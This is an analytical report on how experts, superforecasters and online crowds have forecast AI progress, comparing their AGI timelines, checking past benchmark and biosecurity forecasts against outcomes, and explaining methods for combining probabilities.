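In the eighth wave, LEAP's panelists also estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Those who imagined this happening then gave a year for it, and the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

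The post defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote describes a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no limit on cost. The sentence that reports the experts' 80% refers to the main-text definition, so panelists probably saw that one, though this isn't certain from the post.

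News stories could easily report 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. That would be too early, because the year assumes that the vote happens before 2100. If a single forecaster gave all the experts' median answers, her overall probabilities would be:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
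| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

Her overall chance would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. The date also refers to when panelists agree that AGI has arrived, which some may be slow to accept and others may accept too early.

Even so, these superforecasters seem much less sceptical than those in the earlier tournament, whose median forecast was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Much of the difference could come from the definitions, since the earlier tournament counted only AI that could replace all human labor or transform the world as profoundly.

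### Risks and benefits in slow and rapid worlds

In later waves, panelists forecast what would happen if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, from June and July.

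| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Most of the experts presumably hold both the hopes and the fears in the right-hand column. They also expected average life satisfaction to stay nearly flat in either world.

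The figures don't isolate the effect of speed, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways. A panelist might think, for example, that rapid progress is more likely if governments fail to regulate AI. Her higher forecast of catastrophe would then partly reflect the lack of regulation.

A question in the ninth wave also came close to resolving almost at once. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered an end to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already out and the question covered only initial releases. That follows the criteria, but anyone who reads the forecast as one about government intervention in general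 would reasonably think the forecast event had happened.

### A crowd that can update at any time

Unlike LEAP panelists, Metaculus users can update their forecasts without waiting for organisers to repeat a question. The platform has two long-running questions about AGI. The less demanding one concerns "weakly general" AI, which The Decoder describes as a single system that can do tasks a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and can explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

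The harder question also requires a single system. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. It must also show robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge and programming, according to Longterm Wiki.

In October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the crowd's probability for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

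The forecast date for general AI has moved back and forth. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025. It was still February 2033 in June 2026, then moved more than two years earlier in four months. A monthly panel that repeated the question only after nine months could have missed most of this movement.

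The published medians don't show whose views changed. Between February and October 2025, the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,800, so newcomers may have helped push the date later. Between June and October 2026, the number stayed at roughly 1,900, which makes it more likely that existing users revised their forecasts. Metaculus could check this by following individual users, as LEAP follows its panelists.

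The crowd's forecasts aren't entirely consistent either. On another Metaculus question, the median wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the crowd's date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date for general AI. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, so most of the crowd may not have made this mistake.

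### Six dates for five different events

The table sets the panels' current dates side by side. The AI Impacts dates come from its latest wave.

| Respondents | When asked | What has to happen | Condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
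| AI Impacts, published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than workers | None | 2098 |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | One system passes a short list of student-level tests | None | 2027 |
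| Metaculus users | October 2026 | One system passes a hard Turing test and tests of robotics, knowledge and programming | None | 2030 |

Differences in difficulty explain only some of these gaps. AGI as LEAP defines it should be easier to build than a machine that does every task, since it needn't do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a human. Yet LEAP's experts gave the later date, and that date would be even later without their condition.

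LEAP's dates may be later partly because the two surveys combine answers differently. AI Impacts averages all its respondents' probability curves, which gives people with early dates a strong influence on the result, while LEAP reports the median answer. LEAP's dates may also be later because it requires a majority to agree, and because its experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers.

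The Metaculus question requires a robot and LEAP's doesn't, yet the Metaculus date is about 20 years earlier. Passing a fixed list of tests may be much easier than outperforming professionals in every office job, and as Longterm Wiki notes, a system could pass all the tests and still be unable to replace workers. The Metaculus users also chose to take part, and they answered several months after LEAP's panelists. Their date in June was February 2033, so the difference in timing explains at most two or three years of the gap, unless LEAP's panelists have since changed their forecasts much more than the Metaculus users have. The rest must come from differences in the definitions and in who answered.

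### Whether the forecasts are worth the money

A forecaster who had spent about a year at the top of the rankings on the prediction market Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) that all this work has achieved very little. He estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year on Metaculus. Other causes can point to hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria, but he sees no comparable list of decisions that forecasts have improved. He thinks forecasting survives because effective altruists enjoy it and it feels productive. He also argues that if forecasts were really useful, funders would mostly pay for answers to important questions, whereas they have mostly paid for platforms and tools.

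Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, answered in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He says the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. He compares the institute to think tanks and data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. He admits that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream" he had for it, and that typical experts and superforecasters have disappointed him by often underestimating progress in AI capabilities. LEAP is now trying to identify the people who forecast AI best.

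Rosenberg's clearest public example is Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to settle their disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg says this partly inspired the funder to pay for better benchmarks. That is a sensible use of a forecast, but the funder also helped pay for LEAP, so the example shows influence on one of the institute's own backers.

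One commenter in the discussion thought the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction was absurdly low, and that the institute's advice could have made AI companies' policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the work with companies had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which experts and superforecasters tend to agree. Another commenter objected that a decision informed by a forecast isn't necessarily a better one. Rosenberg agreed, and said the institute had mostly shared its evidence privately with its funders.

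The critic seems right that the public evidence doesn't yet justify the spending. But comparing forecasting with malaria nets sets a standard that almost no policy research could meet, and his evidence is about forecasting in general, much of which is betting on sports and cryptocurrency prices. LEAP gives decision-makers a dated record of what the experts they consult expected, which they can't get from those markets. The value of that record depends largely on whether they can use it to decide whom to trust.

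## Forecasts of AI progress checked against outcomes

Sarma and colleagues consider the shortage of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses. Nobody can score forecasts about 2050 yet, but enough shorter-term forecasts have resolved since 2016 to show a pattern. Panels have usually underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. They have also clearly overestimated some developments in robotics, laboratory work and public opinion.

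### The milestones of 2016

In the first AI Impacts survey, machine-learning researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code, to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the estimates about six and a half years later. Because the definition gave labs a year to do the task, he looked at what the researchers had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years.

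He judged that AI systems had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, and that the median forecasts implied about nine. Counting through his list gives this breakdown:

| Chance the researchers gave within 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecast total was close partly because errors cancelled. Four tasks with at least an even chance of success failed. Three were games (winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, and mastering Atari games after 20 minutes of training), and the fourth was folding laundry. Six tasks with less than an even chance succeeded, and most of them involved language or code, such as writing Python and answering open-ended questions. The researchers therefore seem to have been too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about chatbots.

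Levermore gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored the same, but would have needed to know in advance that about 31% of the tasks would succeed. The score makes the forecasts look less accurate than they were, because he rounded each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had given. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he entered it at 10%. He entered six of the ten achieved tasks at 10%, and those six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

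The researchers had some idea which tasks would come first, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the tasks. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 also worsened the score. But he had to judge for himself whether a system had met each milestone, and he thought the true number achieved could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

A check in 2023 also couldn't show that a forecast was much too late. The researchers gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051, 35 years after their forecast. No system had won by 2023, which was consistent with that date. But AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025, and the forecast now looks decades too late.

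### The record that jumped on the last day

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The two that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level.

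When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The crowd forecast 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual record was 50.3%. On MMLU it forecast 57%, and the record was 68%. The crowd had considered both results very unlikely. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower at recognising images altered to fool the system.

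The crowd had also forecast a little over 50% on MATH for June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. The record reached that level three years early. He concluded that he would have done worse than the crowd, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse still. He had no advance predictions from researchers to prove this, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do.

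This miss is harder to interpret because Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. Steinhardt's next review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), says the result raised the record from 7% to 50%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, on 29 June, the forecast of 12.7% would therefore have been too high.

The crowd still made a mistake, because its range gave almost no probability to a sudden jump. A forecaster who thought a breakthrough was possible but couldn't predict when it would come should have put most of her probability near 7% and a meaningful share far above it. The miss is good evidence that the crowd expected steady progress, but weaker evidence of how much progress it expected over several years, because one day made so much difference.

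### The second year and the record of Metaculus

After the 2022 results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and compared them with those of Hypermind and Metaculus. The record on MATH rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd had made very similar forecasts on the same date, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* rates them slightly better than his.

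Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their predicted range. They had less excuse this time, because Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that their median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from simply combining two existing methods, and the Hypermind forecasts he scored date from a month after his own.

This is a good result for Metaculus, but it covers only two questions in one year. Both forecasts also came just after the jump in MATH scores, when forecasters had a new reason to expect fast progress. They are not strong support for the platform's forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which depends on much more than benchmark scores.

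*AI Forecasting Two Years In* also ranks the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament (XPT) above its superforecasters. The tournament asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt used Metaculus' updated forecast for 2024 in place of an outcome. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the specialists'. Both groups therefore looked likely to have underestimated progress, with the superforecasters further off than the specialists.

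He became more optimistic that machine-learning researchers can forecast well when they write down numbers and have an incentive to be right. The pessimistic predictions he remembered from the year before had come from hallway conversations. His own improvement shows that one researcher can get better with practice, but not that researchers in general became better calibrated between 2022 and 2023.

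### Four outcomes that the 2022 tournament thought unlikely

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how likely each group had thought the results that AI actually reached:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
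| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These outcomes agree with Steinhardt's provisional ranking. Any one of them could have been bad luck. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, but only if the questions were independent. They weren't, because better language models raise scores on all four. A forecaster who underestimated language models would get all four wrong, so the table is better evidence of one large shared mistake than of four separate ones.

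By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

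In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. A tournament with more climate questions would have made the superforecasters look better, even with everyone's skill unchanged. The climate results also count against the idea that people can't imagine fast technological change, since forecasters expected climate progress that didn't happen.

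### A virology test and a virology laboratory

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey.

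The forecasts in the second survey were too high. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that are important steps in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would finish all three tasks.

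| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the other two groups. The difference between the novice groups' actual results was not statistically significant. Each group had about 75 novices, so the percentages represent only four or five people. Even so, the 27% forecast was far too high.

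The virologists did worst, but much of their error had nothing to do with AI. They thought 30% of novices would succeed with only the internet, more than four times the true share. Their median forecasts with and without AI differed by ten points, and the superforecasters' differed by eight. So the virologists may have expected about as much help from AI as the superforecasters did, and misjudged mainly how hard laboratory work is for beginners. The ranking of the groups is uncertain, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

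The two surveys also raise doubts about conditional forecasts. In the first, the experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match the top virology team. AI then did so, but in the second survey, a different group's median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. Perhaps many in the second group hadn't heard about the test result or disagreed with the first group, or perhaps people overestimate how much news will change their minds. These two samples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

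After learning the laboratory result, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. These forecasts could be too low if the models' practical usefulness catches up with their test scores.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a publication that explains developments in AI, invited its readers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its newsletter. They were self-selected and unusually bullish, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The table comes from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges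 contained it.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
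| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts are much better than those of 2021 and 2022, but the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath is partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath in the company's own test. Forecasters who had just seen this large jump expected another one. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

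Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that companies train their models to do well on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly to the ceiling once they start to rise. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and doubted that faulty questions had held the scores down, but a later audit makes that explanation more plausible. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that OpenAI found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A system that always wrote correct code but had never seen the tests might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the median forecast.

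The forecasters' largest error was underestimating revenue, even though they expected more from AI than nearly anyone else. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many participants said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

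The forecasters overestimated the growth in public concern about AI. They expected it to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half or less. Some of those with the highest forecasts assumed that AI would visibly disrupt the job market during the year and that voters would react.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Many participants had doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help with a biological weapon. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 partly supports their doubts, because it found no measurable benefit for novices. A company's rating reflects its own judgement, and a cautious company may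 raise it before anyone has shown that novices succeed more often with a model's help.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse, but the difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group is right about the longer term.

### LEAP's early results

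LEAP is little more than a year old, but AI has already reached some levels that its experts did not expect until years later. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Under the resolution criteria, the answer for 2026 must now be at least 33%.

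The gap looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one when the question was open, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert forecast 14%, or about two problems, which was three too few. The question also counts the best score on any version of the set, and each version has so few problems that one lucky result can decide the outcome.

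In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two.

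The measure has to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses tasks that AI completes half the time, gives roughly that pace for the whole period since 2019 but a much faster one since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time for the 80% measure at 4.2 months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would become six by the end of December. The panel's forecasts are much closer to the long-run average than to the recent trend.

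LEAP's median expert also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. That tier had only 43 problems after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, but a system that solves nearly all of them should also score at least 75% on the easier ones. AI therefore probably reached 75% about four years earlier than the median expert expected.

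The panel's 60% forecast for the Millennium Prize problems, from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), might also resolve well before 2040. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI has since made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. OpenAI's claim alone doesn't settle the question, and the company warns that its new results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

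These cases don't prove that LEAP's experts underestimate everything, because a forecast for 2030 can turn out too low in 2026, while nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. If half of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 were too low and half too high, all the errors visible so far would still be underestimates. The panel's forecast that AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, for example, could be much too high, but nobody can prove that yet. The same caution applies to the virology test, but not to the Hypermind contest or AI Digest's survey, where every question had a fixed date and errors in either direction could appear.

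### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

A popular explanation is that people extend a straight line while progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability. Progress on three of them sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, fit a single straight line. This may be because WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

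Linear thinking is a good explanation for LEAP's forecast of METR's measure, but not for the Hypermind miss on MATH, because that jump came in 2022, before reasoning models existed. The record rose by 43 points at once after staying flat for most of a year, so a forecaster who fitted a straight line or an upward curve to the earlier scores would have missed it too. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks part of the problem was that people didn't extend the trend at all, and instead reasoned that the tasks were hard or that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

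Another explanation is that forecasters, and superforecasters in particular, give too much weight to base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Relying on base rates works well on most questions but leads to errors on new AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that always predicting "no change" did better than individual participants across the XPT's resolved questions, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

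However, base rates can also point to rapid change. A commenter on Steinhardt's review mentioned LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who had collected histories like this in 2021 would have given a jump on MATH a reasonable chance. Forecasters seem to have erred more in choosing which past events to compare with than in using base rates.

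Hypermind's website limited how wide a range contestants could enter, which made some of the misses look worse. Eli Lifland, a contestant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have contained the result without this limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast without the limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the record on MATH would be above 50.3% in 2026. The record reached 50.3% in 2022.

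The errors were mostly in the same direction, which narrow ranges can't explain. If a forecaster's central estimate is right but the range is too narrow, results should fall above and below the range about equally often. In the XPT, all four headline results for AI were higher than expected. By contrast, the 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey contained between 70% and 87% of the benchmark results, close to the intended 80%, and the central forecasts were also much more accurate.

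The choice of benchmarks probably explains more of the forecasters' underestimates than is usually recognised. Organisers like to ask about tests that AI still fails, because a question about a solved test would be uninteresting. The best score on such a test starts near zero and can never fall, so only a surprise on the high side can be large. Companies also work hardest on the benchmarks that people watch. The two clearest overestimates fit this explanation. Progress on the test with altered images was slower than on better-known tests, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was already about 72% after o3, which left little room for a surprise on the high side. An organiser could test the explanation by drawing benchmarks at random, including obscure and half-solved ones.

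This can't be the whole explanation, because AI Digest's participants also forecast only about half of the actual revenue. Revenue can fall, and a company can't raise it by training a model on test answers.

A simpler cause is that forecasters often don't know what AI can already do. In the XPT's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because most of them had missed Google's 50% result from that summer. They raised their forecasts once they learned of it. The experts may have done better at first only because they had already heard about it. Even forecasters who read every published result know less than the companies, which test their models for months before release. A commenter on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, who had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT, wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU questions because he knew GPT-4's score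 many months before the public did. When a question closes within a year, a delay of several months means outsiders are partly forecasting results that already exist.

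## Combining forecasts and comparing the groups' accuracy

A panel's headline forecast depends partly on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five panelists put the chance of some AI disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 15.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 7.2%. An organiser could honestly publish any of these, although the largest is about three times the smallest.

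### Three ways to combine five probabilities

To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser divides each probability by one minus that probability, so that 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The five odds are then 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 0.0000027, and its fifth root is 0.077. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.077/1.077, or about 7.2%.

The mean comes with a guarantee under the Brier score:

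average of the individual scores = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

The five panelists' scores average 0.0586 if the disaster doesn't happen and 0.7466 if it does. The mean forecast scores 0.0243 and 0.7123, which is better by 0.0343 in both cases. It would beat the panelists' average score for any five forecasts that weren't identical. The median forecast can do worse than that average. Here the median is 5%, which scores 0.9025 if the disaster happens, much worse than the panelists' average of 0.7466.

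The mean is a reasonable choice when any of the panelists might be right and nobody can tell which. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would not want to ignore the person who said 50%. But her answer accounts for 10 of the mean's 15.6 percentage points, so the mean is a poor choice if she may have answered carelessly. Means also keep totals consistent. When LEAP's panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, Murphy and colleagues report means because the medians might not add up to 100%.

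The median is safer against careless answers, but it would still be 5% if the last panelist raised her forecast from 50% to 99%.

The geometric mean of odds suits careful forecasters of rare events, for whom the difference between 1% and 0.1% is as meaningful as the difference between 50% and 9%. It also gives the same result whether panelists update on shared news before their forecasts are combined or the organiser updates the combined forecast. If the news should triple all five panelists' odds, the result is 18.8% either way. With the arithmetic mean, it is 28% if the panelists update first and 36% if the organiser combines first. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else believes, so organisers who use it need to set a minimum probability.

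### When forecasters know different things

All three methods can produce a combined forecast that isn't extreme enough. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50%, and each then finds a piece of evidence that justifies 70%. All three methods give a combined forecast of 70%, which is correct if they found the same evidence. But if their evidence is independent, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew both would have odds of 49:9, or about 84%.

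Some organisers "extremize" the combined forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%. The most accurate method in the Good Judgment Project's third year did this after giving more weight to forecasters with better records, relevant expertise and favourable scores on psychological tests. The more the forecasters' information overlaps, the less organisers should extremize. Members of AI panels probably share much of their information, because they all read about the same model releases, so a large adjustment would be hard to justify.

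Selecting forecasters by skill also helps. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which uses data from a large, multi-year forecasting contest, found that small groups of elite forecasters outperformed larger groups of less skilled ones. It found no statistically detectable difference in accuracy between elite forecasters who traded in a market and those who gave probabilities in teams.

For forecasts of quantities, LEAP's organisers combine the experts' individual distributions into a pooled one, which is similar to taking a mean. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles are closer together, at 9% and 28%, because they don't include the disagreement between experts.

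A pooled distribution describes what a group believes, but it isn't necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. For example, Ana and Ben are each well calibrated, but when they independently reach 70%, the event happens 84% of the time.

### Disagreement as a sign of overconfidence

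Individual doubt made up 49% of the variance in the experts' LEAP forecasts, as noted earlier, but only 37% in the public's. These shares give some information about calibration before any question resolves. For any set of central forecasts and any outcome,

average squared error = variance of the central forecasts + squared error of their average

If forecasters disagree widely, many of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is. A well-calibrated forecaster's squared error should on average match the variance of her own distribution. Over many questions, well-calibrated forecasters' individual uncertainty should therefore be at least as large as their disagreement with each other, and larger unless their average forecast is exactly right every time.

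The experts fall slightly short of that standard, but the gap could be an artefact of fitting curves to three percentiles. The public falls much further short. Its members' average squared error must be at least 63/37, or about 1.7, times what their own ranges imply. Careless answers may explain some of this, but the typical member of the public seems overconfident.

### The 2022 tournament's results on all subjects

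The 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Errors in different units, such as $3 per kilogram of hydrogen and 20 points on a mathematics test, can't be added together, so the Forecasting Research Institute gives the gaps between groups in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts these to positions among participants. The 3rd percentile comes from the institute, and the other two positions are calculated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

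| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | 57th |
| Median of the participants' forecasts against an individual | about 1 | 84th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | −1.82 | 3rd |

The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, and it was less than a fifth of the improvement from taking the median of many forecasts. On questions like these, consulting several people helps much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

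The public was much less accurate than the participants, which shows that the participants had some skill or put in more effort. They had four months, prizes and teammates, so the gap isn't evidence of ability alone.

Individuals did worse than a rule that always predicted no change, and they also failed to beat one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The tournament included many rare events and slow-moving quantities, which partly excuses these results, but they still weaken the case for paying a panel, because extending a trend costs almost nothing.

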